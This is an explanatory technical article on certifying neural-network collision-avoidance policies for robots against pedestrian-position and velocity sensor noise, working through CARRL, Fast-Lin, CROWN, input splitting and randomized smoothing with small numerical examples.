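# Certified Robustness to Sensor Noise in Collision Avoidance Around Pedestrians

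## The navigation problem and the idea of a noise budget

Collision avoidance is the task of steering a robot or self-driving vehicle to its goal without hitting anyone. The machine's sensors and software estimate the position and velocity of each nearby pedestrian, and these estimates are all slightly wrong. Robustness certification is one way to account for this error. An engineer sets a limit on the error in each input, and the list of these limits is called the noise budget. An algorithm then computes a guarantee about the output of the machine's neural network, a function with many parameters that training fits to data. The guarantee holds for every true situation within those limits.

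Suppose a robot is driving straight towards its goal while a pedestrian crosses its path. If we treat both as discs with a radius of 0.5 m, they collide when their centres come within 1 m of each other. The robot estimates that driving straight on will take it past the pedestrian with 1.2 m between their centres. That leaves a gap of 20 cm, which is tight but enough, and straight on is the fastest way to the goal. But the pedestrian is actually 30 cm closer to the robot's line than estimated, so the centres come within 0.9 m and the two collide. A slight turn would have taken a little longer but cleared the pedestrian in both the estimated and actual positions.

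Lütjens, Everett and How (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a scene much like this one. Two discs of radius 0.5 m tried to swap places, and random noise shifted the observed position of one of them by up to 0.4 m. An ordinary neural network steered the other disc into a collision. With a certification step, the same network steered it past the first disc to its goal. This was a single illustrative run, so it gives no collision rate, but the collision is the kind of failure the method is meant to prevent.

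### From sensor to policy

The steering software receives pedestrian positions after several processing steps. A sensor, typically a camera or a lidar (a scanner that measures distances with laser pulses), produces raw measurements. A detector picks out the measurements that belong to people. A tracker links detections of the same person over time and estimates how that person is moving. Finally, a rule called the policy turns the estimates into a movement command.

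Everett, Chen and How built such a chain for less than $1,000 from one flat-scanning lidar and three depth cameras (*Collision Avoidance in Pedestrian-Rich Environments with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). Their software grouped the lidar points into clusters, and a classifier running on the camera images labelled some clusters as pedestrians. The robot drove among six people at walking speed.

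Newer robots keep much the same arrangement. *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot whose tracker starts to follow a person only when an image detector and a cluster of lidar points agree. A Kalman filter, which blends each new measurement with a prediction from earlier ones, then updates the estimates of the person's position and velocity. The policy runs ten times a second and takes in up to 20 pedestrians within 10 m. The paper lists detection errors and sensor noise among the system's limitations because both degrade the velocity estimates and therefore the robot's ability to avoid people.

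Velocity estimates are especially sensitive to noise because these trackers infer them from successive positions. If two positions are measured 0.1 seconds apart and each is wrong by up to 5 cm, dividing their difference by the elapsed time can give a velocity that is wrong by 1 m/s, which is not far from walking pace. Averaging over a longer history reduces the error, but the estimate then lags when someone suddenly stops or turns. *KinematicRL* (2026) uses this approach and calls the estimation of positions and velocities from a flat-scanning lidar alone "nontrivial", though Everett, Chen and How had called it straightforward. The robot in *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026) avoids the problem because its policy receives positions but no velocities.

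The time between sensor readings adds another error. The depth camera in *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) provides positions and velocities 15 times a second. A person walking at 1.4 m/s moves about 9 cm between readings, so even a perfect measurement soon goes out of date.

The policy receives all of this as an observation vector, which is a list of numbers. In the version of Everett, Chen and How, the robot's own entries are its distance to the goal, preferred speed, heading and radius. Each pedestrian adds a position (two numbers), a velocity (two more), a radius, the distance to the robot and the sum of the two radii. The list is far shorter than a colour image of 480 by 360 pixels, which contains 518,400 numbers. It also suits certification because most entries have a physical unit, so an engineer can say how wrong each one might plausibly be, which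 is much harder for a pixel.

The list has a serious gap because it covers only the people the detector has found. In *HiCrowd* (2026), a museum robot's forward-facing camera could not see pedestrians to the sides or rear. A missed pedestrian has no entry in the vector, so a limit on the error of each entry does not protect them.

### Reinforcement learning and the Q-value

The policies are trained by reinforcement learning. A program tries actions, usually in simulation, collects numerical rewards, and adjusts its parameters to collect more. In the simulation by Lütjens and colleagues, the reward was 1 for reaching the goal, −0.25 for a collision and 0 otherwise. At each step the policy chose one of 11 changes of heading, up to 30 degrees to either side, while the speed stayed at 1 m/s.

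With rewards like these, most steps earn nothing, and a good turn pays off only much later. The learner therefore needs a number for the eventual worth of an action. That number is the Q-value:

Q(s, a) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here s is the current state, a is the action taken now, and r₀, r₁, r₂, … are the rewards at this step and the following ones. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.97, the value Everett, Chen and How used, a goal reward of 1 received 20 steps from now is worth about 0.54, so faster routes score higher as long as they do not end in a collision.

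A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that estimates these values. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced it for video games. The network takes in the state and outputs a Q-value for every possible action in a single pass. The usual policy then takes the action with the highest Q-value. If, in the crossing scene, the network outputs 0.6 for driving straight on and 0.5 for the slight turn, the robot drives straight on. Given the pedestrian's true position, the network might have output −0.2 for driving straight on and 0.45 for the turn, and the robot would have turned.

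In this field, "Q-value" nearly always means the network's prediction, which can be wrong even when the observation is perfect. In *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Everett, Lütjens and How (2020) assume that training has made the network match the best achievable values, though they acknowledge that real training falls slightly short of this. A guarantee about a Q-value therefore applies to the network's prediction, and it applies to the pedestrian only to the extent that the network has learned the task.

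### One limit for each input

Write the noise budget as ε = (ε₁, ε₂, …, εₙ), with one number for each of the n entries in the observation vector. Each number is the largest error assumed for its entry. If the observed value of entry i is sᵢ, the true value lies somewhere between sᵢ − εᵢ and sᵢ + εᵢ. A budget for the crossing scene might look like this (the values are illustrative):

| Entry | Unit | Limit |
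|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian's position, each coordinate | m | 0.3 |
| Pedestrian's velocity, each coordinate | m/s | 0.2 |
| Pedestrian's radius | m | 0.1 |
| Robot's own radius | m | 0 |

A single noise limit does not suit the whole list, because the entries measure different quantities. A limit of 0.3 is right for position, but it also allows an error of 0.3 m/s in each velocity coordinate, which over three seconds can put the pedestrian 0.9 m from where the robot expects them. It also allows the robot's own radius to be anything from 0.2 m to 0.8 m, although anyone can check the radius with a tape measure. The robot would end up avoiding situations that cannot occur. A limit low enough to suit velocity would not cover the position error. The limit's meaning also depends on the choice of units, since 0.3 km/h is only 0.08 m/s. This problem does not arise for images because every pixel uses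 the same brightness scale.

Lütjens and colleagues therefore made the budget a vector. In their pedestrian experiments, they set the same limit for both coordinates of the other agent's position and zero for everything else.

A noise budget should account for entries that depend on one another. The vector of Everett, Chen and How contains both the pedestrian's position and the distance to the pedestrian, which the software computes from the position. A 30 cm error in position can therefore cause an error of up to 30 cm in the distance. If an engineer budgets for error in the position but not in the distance, the true state can fall outside the budget even when the position error is within its limit.

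### Boxes and discs

The limit on each input's error does not determine which combinations of errors count as possible. For example, the pedestrian's x and y coordinates might each have a limit of 0.3 m. If the two errors can vary independently within those limits, the possible true positions fill a square, 0.6 m on a side, centred on the estimate. The symbol for this box-shaped set is ℓ∞ ("ell-infinity"). The other option is to limit the straight-line length of the error to 0.3 m, which gives a disc, written ℓ2.

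An error of 0.25 m in both coordinates shows the difference. Each component is under 0.3 m, but the total error is 0.35 m, so the true position is inside the square but outside the disc. The corners of the square are 0.42 m from the estimate.

When the limits differ, the square becomes a rectangle and the disc becomes an ellipse. Everett, Lütjens and How cover both shapes with one definition. They divide each error by its own limit, then measure the size of the resulting list. For the rectangle, the size is the largest ratio in the list. For the ellipse, it is the square root of the sum of the squared ratios. Either way, the true state is within the budget if the size is at most 1. An entry with a limit of zero is allowed no error.

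The choice between the box and the ellipse matters more as the number of uncertain inputs grows. With 20 inputs, a corner of the box is √20, or about 4.5, times the ellipse's limit, so only the box allows all 20 errors to reach their limits at once. If an engineer knows only the separate limits, the box is the only safe choice, because using the ellipse requires a reason to think that large errors do not coincide. Lütjens and colleagues used the box because their noise could put the observed position anywhere in a square around the true one.

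Lütjens and colleagues distinguish the square in the crossing scene from a bigger circle around the pedestrian. A bigger circle only makes the pedestrian larger, whereas Q-values also reflect how people move, including whether they tend to step aside. In examples that Everett, Lütjens and How worked through, enlarging the radius to cover the whole region of uncertainty was the more pessimistic approach.

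### The budget and the actual error

The budget is an assumption an engineer makes in advance, perhaps from a sensor's datasheet or measured errors. The perturbation is the error present in a given observation, and it can be larger or smaller than the budget. In the crossing scene the perturbation is 0.3 m, which falls within a budget of 0.3 m but exceeds a budget of 0.1 m.

The simulated run described earlier shows this mismatch. The noise reached 0.4 m, but the certified policy that avoided the collision had a budget of only 0.1 m. If the noise in the two coordinates was independent, both errors stayed within 0.1 m in only about one observation in sixteen, and the certificate did not cover the rest. The robot's success is an encouraging experimental result, but the mathematics did not guarantee it.

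Perturbations also differ in whether they are random or chosen by an attacker. In the crossing scene, driving straight on causes a collision only if the pedestrian is more than 20 cm closer to the robot's line than estimated. With random noise spread evenly between −0.3 m and 0.3 m, that happens one time in six. An attacker who can alter the observation would make it happen every time. Lütjens and colleagues simulated such an attacker with an algorithm that measures how the network's outputs respond to each input, then pushes the observation to the edge of the error set in the direction that makes the worst action look attractive. They note that such attacks are possible wherever a robot sends its sensor readings over an insecure messaging system.

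Certification treats random noise and attacks alike because its guarantee covers every point in the error set. Nobody has to model the attacker or know the distribution of the noise. The drawback is that the robot guards at every step against a worst case that random noise may rarely produce.

### Certification, verification and approval

Suppose the slight turn's lowest Q-value over all positions in the square is 0.40. Exact verification methods would find this minimum. Robustness certification instead computes a lower bound, say 0.35, which may be below the true minimum but never above it. If the certified bound for driving straight on is −0.25, then the turn is the better choice in the worst case, and the robot can choose it without computing the exact minimums.

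The reason for settling is that exact verification can take too long. For the most common kind of network, the problem is NP-complete, so the computing time can increase sharply as the network grows. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reports that an exact method could take a few hours to check one input to a network with 300 hidden neurons. A robot that picks a new action ten times a second cannot wait that long. Researchers are still developing faster tools, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest yearly contest over speed and network size.

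Verification and certification also tend to produce different kinds of results. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) describes verification as checking whether a network's decision stays the same across the whole error set. The result is yes, no or, for approximate tools, unsure. That is useful to an engineer working offline, but "no" or "unsure" is of little use to a robot two metres from a pedestrian, which still has to act. Certification provides a lower bound for each action, which the robot can use to choose between them.

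Neither procedure is related to the legal certification of a vehicle, which is a public authority's decision about the whole machine, including its brakes, sensors and behaviour in traffic. A certified lower bound is a mathematical fact about one network's output, given a noise budget that someone chose.

### From image classifiers to pedestrians

The idea began with image classifiers. In 2013 researchers found adversarial examples, pictures with tiny changes that make a network mislabel them. Many proposed defences failed once attackers improved their methods, so some researchers turned to proofs. Weng and colleagues wanted to find a single limit on how much every pixel could change without any risk of changing the label. Their algorithm, Fast-Lin, gave a guaranteed but cautious limit. On small networks it ran more than 10,000 times faster than the exact method, but its limits were two to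 three times smaller than the exact ones. Lütjens and colleagues quote a gap of about 10%, as if it too were measured against exact verification. Weng and colleagues got that figure by comparing Fast-Lin with slower methods that are also approximate.

Lütjens and colleagues applied Fast-Lin to pedestrian avoidance in 2019 and called their method CARRL, for Certified Adversarially-Robust Reinforcement Learning. A year later the same three researchers, in Everett, Lütjens and How, expanded the name as Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning. CARRL replaces the single number with a vector. It also starts from the error that the robot must withstand and looks for the action with the highest certified lower bound, whereas Weng's group started from a decision and asked how much error it could withstand.

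## How a certified bound is computed and used to choose an action

CARRL computes its certified lower bounds quickly by replacing the network with a linear function that never exceeds the network's output within the noise budget. The minimum of a linear function over a box can be computed in one line of arithmetic, and the network's output is never below that minimum.

### A network small enough to work by hand

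Suppose the robot sees one pedestrian and can either drive straight on or turn. The observation vector has two entries. The offset x is the pedestrian's sideways distance from the robot's path, and the lateral velocity v is the speed at which the pedestrian is moving further from it. The robot observes x = 0.5 m and v = 0.2 m/s, and its network predicts these Q-values:

Q(straight) = ReLU(x + v)

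Q(turn) = 0.35

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The sum x + v is the pedestrian's offset one second from now. The network predicts more reward for driving straight on when this offset is larger, and none if the pedestrian is about to step into the path. Turning is slower but scores 0.35 wherever the pedestrian is. Driving straight on scores 0.7 at the observed values, so the ordinary policy chooses it.

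The calculation is the same for a real network, which has many such units. The network Lütjens and colleagues trained had two layers of 64 units and produced 11 Q-values.

### An interval for every unit

Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the total, z, through ReLU. The calculation starts by finding the lowest and highest values z can take, l and u, when the true state may lie anywhere in the budget.

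For a unit in the first layer, each input can shift z by at most its noise limit times the size of its weight. Both weights in the example are 1, so with a budget of ε = (0.3, 0.1), meaning 0.3 m for the offset and 0.1 m/s for the velocity, z lies between 0.3 and 1.1.

If a unit's limits l and u are both positive, the unit is active and ReLU leaves its input unchanged. If both are negative, the unit is inactive and its output is always zero. In either case, the unit is linear for all noise within the budget. If l is negative and u is positive, the unit is undecided, because the bend in ReLU falls inside the interval. Undecided units are the only source of looseness in the final bound.

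Interval bound propagation, the quickest way to bound later layers, feeds each layer's intervals into the next. Its bounds can be loose because it doesn't account for the inputs that units share. For example, a later unit might compute ReLU(x + v) − ReLU(x), with a noise budget of 0.3 m for the offset x and zero for the velocity v. The first term lies between 0.4 and 1.0 and the second between 0.2 and 0.8, so interval arithmetic allows a difference as low as −0.4. But both ReLUs are active over these ranges, so the difference is always v, which is 0.2.

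Fast-Lin avoids much of this loss by writing each unit's total as a linear function of the original inputs. Weng and colleagues work forward one layer at a time, treating each layer's units as the network's outputs, computing l and u for each unit, and using these limits to handle the next layer. Computing the final bound takes about as much computation as running the network normally, because most of the work is multiplying the same weight matrices.

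### Straight lines for undecided units

Fast-Lin encloses each undecided ReLU between two parallel lines:

u/(u − l) · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of ReLU's bent graph. The lower line has the same slope and passes through the origin.

With a budget of (0.8, 0.2), x + v can range from −0.3 to 1.7, so the unit is undecided. The slope is 1.7/2.0 = 0.85, and the lower line gives a certified lower bound of 0.85 × (−0.3) = −0.255 for driving straight on. The true minimum is 0, since ReLU is never negative.

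In general the lower line bottoms out at u·l/(u − l), which falls further below zero as the interval widens on either side. (In discussing this, Everett, Lütjens and How print the denominator as u + l, but their own definition of the line gives u − l.)

The calculation uses the upper or lower line depending on the sign of the weight that follows the ReLU. If a third action were worth 1 − ReLU(x + v), its value would be lowest where the ReLU is highest, so its lower bound would need the upper line. That line reaches 1.7 at the top of the interval, so the bound is 1 − 1.7 = −0.7. This bound is exact because the upper line meets the ReLU at both ends of the interval.

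### The closed form

Once every undecided unit has its line, a linear function of the state lies below the action's Q-value:

Q(s, a) ≥ A·s + Γ for every state s within the budget

A is a list with one number per input, and Γ is a constant. For a network with one hidden layer, they are

A = w D W

Γ = c + w D (b − H)

W and b are the hidden layer's weights and biases, while w and c are the weights and bias that turn the hidden units' outputs into this action's Q-value. D is a diagonal matrix whose entry for each hidden unit is 1 if the unit is active, 0 if inactive, and the slope u/(u − l) if undecided. H has an entry of l for each undecided unit with a negative weight in w, which switches the calculation from the lower line to the upper one, and zero for the rest. Deeper networks repeat the multiplication once per layer.

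The remaining step is to find the lowest value of A·s + Γ over the budget. Write the true state as s + y ⊙ ε, where s now stands for the observation. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry, and for a box-shaped budget each entry of y can be anything from −1 to 1. Input i then changes the total by Aᵢεᵢyᵢ. The worst case sets every yᵢ to 1 or −1, whichever makes that product negative, and so subtracts εᵢ|Aᵢ| for each input. The result is the formula at the centre of CARRL:

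Q_l = −‖ε ⊙ A‖_q + A·s + Γ

Q_l is the certified lower bound for one action. A·s + Γ is the linear function's value at the observation, and the first term is a deduction for uncertainty. The double bars with subscript q denote the size of a list of numbers. This is the sum of the absolute values for a box (q = 1) and the square root of the sum of the squares for an ellipse (q = 2). In general, an ℓp set uses the q that satisfies 1/p + 1/q = 1.

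With the budget of (0.8, 0.2), A is (0.85, 0.85) and Γ is 0. A·s is 0.595, and the deductions are 0.68 for the offset and 0.17 for the velocity. The bound is therefore 0.595 − 0.68 − 0.17 = −0.255, as before.

The deduction weights each noise limit by the network's sensitivity to that input. If the network used a three-second horizon and computed ReLU(x + 3v), a velocity limit of 0.1 m/s would add 0.3 to the deduction instead of 0.1, as long as the unit stayed active. An input with a limit of zero adds nothing, and neither does an input that the network ignores, however noisy it is. An engineer can therefore see which sensor error adds most to the deduction in a given situation.

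Fast-Lin multiplies the norm by a single number ε, whereas CARRL puts a vector ε inside the norm so that each input can have its own limit. A single limit of 0.3 for both inputs would give a bound of 0.1 for driving straight on. With a velocity limit of 0.1 m/s instead, the bound is 0.3.

### Choosing the action

In the example, picking the action with the highest Q_l gives:

| Budget (offset, velocity) | Range of x + v | Unit | Bound for straight on | Bound for turning | Choice |
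|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.7 | active | 0.7 | 0.35 | straight on |
| (0.3, 0) | 0.4 to 1.0 | active | 0.4 | 0.35 | straight on |
| (0.3, 0.1) | 0.3 to 1.1 | active | 0.3 | 0.35 | turn |
| (0.8, 0.2) | −0.3 to 1.7 | undecided | −0.255 | 0.35 | turn |

With an error budget of zero, CARRL makes the same choice as the ordinary policy. Allowing 0.3 m of position error brings the certified bounds of the two actions close together, and adding 0.1 m/s of velocity error makes the robot turn.

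The shape of the error set can matter just as much. If the budget of (0.3, 0.1) describes an ellipse instead of a box, the deduction falls from 0.4 to 0.32. The bound for driving straight on is then 0.38, and the robot does not turn. CARRL uses box-shaped intervals to sort the units even when the error set is an ellipse. It can label a unit undecided when no state in the ellipse would switch it, which makes the bound looser than necessary.

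On an ordinary desktop processor, computing bounds for all 11 actions of Everett, Lütjens and How's collision-avoidance network took 1.85 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.30 milliseconds to run the network normally. That is easily fast enough for a control loop that runs ten times a second.

### Tighter lines

Bounds get looser as the budget grows, because more units become undecided and their intervals widen. Everett, Lütjens and How checked this by sampling the network's outputs. For small budgets, the certified bounds were close to the lowest sampled Q-values. For a large budget, the lowest sampled value for the sharpest right turn was 0.3, while the certified bound was 0.16.

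Weng and colleagues studied the smallest input error that changes a classifier's decision, measuring error as the sum of the absolute changes to all inputs. They proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate this smallest error to within a factor of about the natural logarithm of the number of neurons for every network. The result does not rule out good bounds on the particular networks that robots use.

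Choosing better lines can improve the bound. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which lets the upper and lower lines have different slopes, chosen separately for each unit. Fast-Lin is the special case in which the slopes are equal. On image classifiers, CROWN certified errors up to 26% larger than Fast-Lin could. It also handles smooth alternatives to ReLU, such as the sigmoid function.

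For an undecided ReLU, the lower line can have any slope from 0 to 1 (*Beta-CROWN*, 2021). In the example with the budget of (0.8, 0.2), a slope of 0 gives a bound of 0, which is exact. A slope of 1 gives −0.3, which is worse than Fast-Lin's −0.255, even though most of the interval is positive and the ReLU has slope 1 there. CROWN picks slopes by a fixed rule, and *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) warns that poor choices compound from layer to layer. A later version, α-CROWN, improves the slopes by gradient descent. Every setting it tries gives a valid bound, so the robot can stop the search whenever it runs out of time.

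Another option, which takes more computation, is to solve a linear program (an optimisation problem with linear constraints) that keeps more than one lower line per unit. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) shows that Fast-Lin and CROWN are both quick, greedy solutions to such a program. The program's bound always lies between the true minimum and Fast-Lin's bound. Everett, Lütjens and How found that, for CARRL with budgets below 0.1 m, both kinds of bound led to the same action more than 99% of the time. The robot's choice depends on the ranking of the actions, which loose bounds often preserve.

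### Splitting the input set

Splitting the error set into smaller cells and bounding each one separately can also tighten a bound. The lowest of the cells' bounds is valid for the whole set. Smaller cells give narrower intervals, so fewer units are undecided and the lines fit the remaining undecided units more closely.

With the earlier budget of (0.8, 0.2), the true offset lies between −0.3 m and 1.3 m. We can split that range in half at 0.5 m. In the half further from the path, x + v is always at least 0.5, so the unit is active and the bound is 0.5. In the nearer half, x + v runs from −0.3 to 0.9 and Fast-Lin's bound is −0.225. The bound for the whole set is the lower of the two, so it rises from −0.255 to −0.225. Splitting the far half would not improve it further, but splitting the near half raises it to −0.19.

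The methods differ in how they choose which cell to split next. Everett, Habibi and How (2020), in *Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Efficient Partitioning*, built on a method that first runs the network on random inputs from the error set. The true output range is at least as wide as the range of these sampled outputs, so a cell whose bounds fall inside the sampled range needs no more splitting. Their greedy version always splits the cell whose bounds extend furthest beyond the sampled range. They combined it with CROWN to compute worst-case Q-values, and in one simulated encounter the tighter bounds let the robot reach its goal sooner.

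Splitting works much less well with many uncertain inputs. In the example, splitting only the offset can never raise the bound above −0.1, however finely it is split. Even when the offset is exactly −0.2 m, the velocity's range of 0 to 0.4 m/s means x + v ranges from −0.2 to 0.2, so the unit remains undecided and the velocity has to be split as well. Halving each of n uncertain inputs once produces 2ⁿ cells, which is 4 for a single pedestrian's position. Five pedestrians with uncertain positions and velocities have 20 uncertain numbers, and halving each one gives more than a million cells. Computing bounds for all of them at 1.85 milliseconds per cell would take about half an hour.

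Everett, Habibi and How found the same trend when they gave each method up to 100 bound calculations on randomly generated networks. With two uncertain inputs, greedy splitting cut the average error of Fast-Lin's lower bounds from 0.28 to 0.004, but with four it cut the error only from 6.2 to 0.74. The networks with four inputs also had more outputs, so the number of inputs may not explain the whole difference. Everett concludes that splitting suits problems with only a handful of uncertain inputs, and that problems with many will probably need a fundamentally different technique.

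Graphics processors have since raised this limit. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that bounds tens of thousands of cells at once and splits only those that remain inconclusive. The million cells produced by halving each input's range once would still take dozens of batches. *Beta-CROWN* splits undecided units instead of inputs, treating the active and inactive cases separately. In the example, this gives the exact minimum of 0 in one step, but each additional undecided unit can double the number of cases.

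### When the robot avoids a bad action

Everett, Lütjens and How make three formal claims about choosing actions by their worst case. Claim 1 concerns bad actions. If driving straight on is worth no more than some number q in at least one possible state, and turning is worth more than q in every possible state, then a robot that compares the exact minimums will not drive straight on. An ordinary policy might drive straight on, because it uses only the observed state. In the example with the budget of (0.3, 0.1), driving straight on could be worth as little as 0.3 and turning is always worth 0.35, but the ordinary policy drives straight on because that action is worth 0.7 in the observed state.

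The claim applies only if at least one action avoids a collision under all sensor noise within the budget. Lütjens and colleagues note that the robot may otherwise stop or run away, even if its Q-values are perfect.

Claim 1 also assumes that the robot has the exact minimums, whereas CARRL has only certified bounds. If the value of turning is changed to −0.1 and the budget is (0.8, 0.2), driving straight on is still never worth less than 0, so it is better than turning in every possible state. But CARRL compares the certified bound for driving straight on, −0.255, with −0.1 and turns. For the claim to apply to CARRL, the good alternative's certified bound, and not just its true minimum, must lie above q.

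### When the choice matches the exact worst case

Under Claim 2, CARRL chooses the same action as a robot that compares exact minimums if the certified bounds are a strictly monotonic function of those minimums. The function has to be increasing, since a decreasing one would reverse the ranking. The condition holds if the bounds are equally loose for every action, or if they are exact.

Only the second case is easy to check on a robot. If no unit is undecided, the network is linear throughout the budget and the bounds are exact. The first three rows of the table meet this condition. The condition holds less often as the budget grows, because wider intervals are more likely to include zero.

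A robot could sometimes confirm its choice even with undecided units. Running the network at any one state within the budget gives an upper limit on the action's minimum value. With the budget of (0.8, 0.2), driving straight has a value of 0 at x = −0.3, v = 0, so its minimum is at most 0. Turning has a certified lower bound of 0.35, so it has the best worst case, even if the bound of −0.255 for driving straight is loose.

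### How much value the choice can lose

Claim 3 limits the price of caution. It compares CARRL's action with the one the robot would have taken had it known the true state. The difference between their Q-values at the true state is at most

(highest upper bound of any action) − (certified lower bound of the chosen action)

The upper bounds come from the same calculation with the lines swapped. With the budget of (0.3, 0.1), driving straight could be worth as much as 1.1 and the chosen turn is worth 0.35, so the robot gives up at most 0.75 by turning. It gives up the full 0.75 if the pedestrian is really 0.8 m from the path and moving away at 0.3 m/s.

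This limit is the certificate in "certified robustness", and it can be quite weak. With a reward of 1 for the goal and −0.25 for a collision, no choice can lose more than 1.25, so a limit of 0.75 rules out less than half of the possible range. The limit can also be much larger than the real loss. With the budget of (0.3, 0), the formula gives 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6, even though driving straight on is the best action in every possible state and the robot loses nothing. This happens because the formula subtracts the lowest value in one state from the highest value in another, although the pedestrian can be in only one of the two positions.

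Bounding the difference between two actions' values directly would avoid this. Weng and colleagues do so for classifiers by subtracting one output's weights from the other's before computing the bound. In the example, the value of turning minus the value of driving straight on is at most −0.05, which proves the loss is zero.

### Preferring predictable actions

Everett, Lütjens and How also propose a rule for engineers who want an action whose value depends little on the noise. It scores each action by

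Q_l − λ(Q_u − Q_l)

Q_u is the upper bound, and λ sets the penalty for a wide range of possible values. With λ = 0, this is ordinary CARRL. With a very large λ, the robot takes the least sensitive action regardless of how good it is.

The rule can choose a lower-value action without making the robot any safer. With the budget of (0.3, 0), driving straight has a range of 0.6 and turning has a range of zero. Any λ above about 0.08 makes the robot turn, although driving straight is better in every possible state. In the extreme case, an action that is certain to cause a collision also has a range of zero, so λ adds no penalty to it.

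The same bounds work for networks that output a preference score for each action instead of a Q-value, as many newer reinforcement learning methods do. The robot takes the action with the highest certified score. Because a preference score doesn't measure reward, the limit on lost value no longer has a clear meaning. Both versions need a finite list of actions to compare. In 2021, Everett still considered extending them to continuous steering an open question.

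### Is the true state inside the budget?

All three claims assume that the sensor error is within the budget. If the robot uses a budget of (0.3, 0) but the pedestrian is actually 0.4 m closer to the path than observed, driving straight on is worth only 0.3, below its certified bound of 0.4, and turning would have been better. The robot can't detect this from the calculation because it never sees the true state.

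The normal distribution, a common model of sensor error, allows arbitrarily large errors with very small probability, so no finite budget covers them all. Everett, Lütjens and How suggest a budget of two standard deviations, which makes the guarantee probabilistic.

The budget also covers only errors in the observation. In the simulation, the other agent stood still, walked straight to its goal or followed one of two collision-avoidance algorithms, and the network's Q-values reflect that mix of behaviors. If a real person behaves differently, the network's prediction can be wrong even when every observed position is exact.

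### Are the Q-values right?

The claims also assume that training has found the best achievable Q-values, written Q*. Everett, Lütjens and How consider the case where every prediction is within some error α of the correct value. The lower bounds must then drop by α, but the chosen action stays the same because every action's bound drops by the same amount.

The unchanged choice may still be the wrong one. With the budget of (0.3, 0) and α = 0.1, driving straight on could actually be worth 0.3 and turning 0.45, but CARRL would still drive straight on. The limit on lost value must also grow by 2α, since the best action may be worth up to α more than predicted and the chosen one up to α less. In practice, α is unknown and unlikely to be the same everywhere. Lütjens and colleagues point out that a large budget includes states far from the training data, where the network is less accurate. Widening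 the budget can therefore make the predictions behind the guarantee less reliable.

The certified number is a lower bound on Q*, and the robot may collect less reward than that number even if the network is perfect. Q* is the value of taking an action now and then acting as well as possible, and the network learned it from noise-free observations. Entering a narrow gap between two people may be worth a lot to a robot that will see them perfectly at the next step, but the real robot will get another noisy observation and may hesitate.

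### A bound on value is not a proof of no collision

A Q-value is an average over everything that might happen next, and it combines progress with safety, so actions with very different collision risks can have the same certificate. With a discount factor of 0.97, the 0.35 for turning could describe a trip that is certain to reach the goal in about 34 steps. Without discounting, and if every trip ends either at the goal or in a collision, 0.35 is also the value of an action that leads to a collision 52% of the time: 0.48 × 1 − 0.52 × 0.25 = 0.35.

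This can affect which action CARRL chooses. An action with even odds of reaching the goal or hitting someone right away is worth 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375. CARRL's rule would select it over a safe detour worth 0.35, because the training rewards make reaching the goal count four times as much as a collision. With a collision penalty of 1, the gamble would be worth 0 and the robot would take the detour. Whoever sets the rewards therefore also decides how much collision risk an action can carry and still have a given bound.

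Only reaching the goal earns a positive reward. In a fully predictable world, a correct positive Q-value would therefore mean that the robot reaches the goal without a collision, provided that it acts optimally from then on. A positive bound is weaker evidence in practice because pedestrians are not fully predictable and the robot's later observations are also noisy.

Proving that no collision can occur requires tracking positions over time instead of bounding a prediction at one moment. Everett's tutorial does this by computing every state that the robot and its surroundings could reach, then checking that none is forbidden. Li and colleagues use their bounding tool to check barrier functions, which define a set of safe states that the controller must keep the robot in.

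## What other certificates guarantee under the same sensor error

CARRL's certified lower bound limits how far one network prediction can fall. Given the same uncertain positions and velocities, some other methods guarantee that the robot's action will not change, or that a whole trip will earn a minimum reward. Others work directly on the geometry and guarantee that the robot and the pedestrian stay apart. Each method defines the noise budget differently, so a 0.3 m limit in one does not give the same protection as in another.

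### An unchanged action

Randomised smoothing gets its guarantee by deliberately adding noise to the input. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) applies it to image classifiers. The program makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and takes the classifier's most common answer. If the true input differs slightly from the observed one, the distributions of their noisy copies still overlap heavily, so the most common answer cannot easily change. This argument doesn't depend on the network's internal structure, so the method can be used on networks too large for CARRL's layer-by-layer bounds.

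Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, applied the idea to Q-values. Their program averages each action's Q-value over the noisy copies, and the robot takes the action with the highest average. That action stays the same for any error whose straight-line length is at most

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the averages for the best and second-best actions, rescaled so that the lowest possible Q-value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Because the program estimates the averages by sampling, the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

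In the two-input example from the previous section, driving straight on is worth ReLU(x + v), turning is worth 0.35, and the robot observes x = 0.5 m and v = 0.2 m/s. If Q-values run from −0.25 to 1 and σ is 0.2 for both inputs, the average for driving straight on is 0.68 and r is about 0.07. The choice would change only at an error of about 0.26. The certificate is this loose because the formula uses only the range of the Q-values, not how steeply they change.

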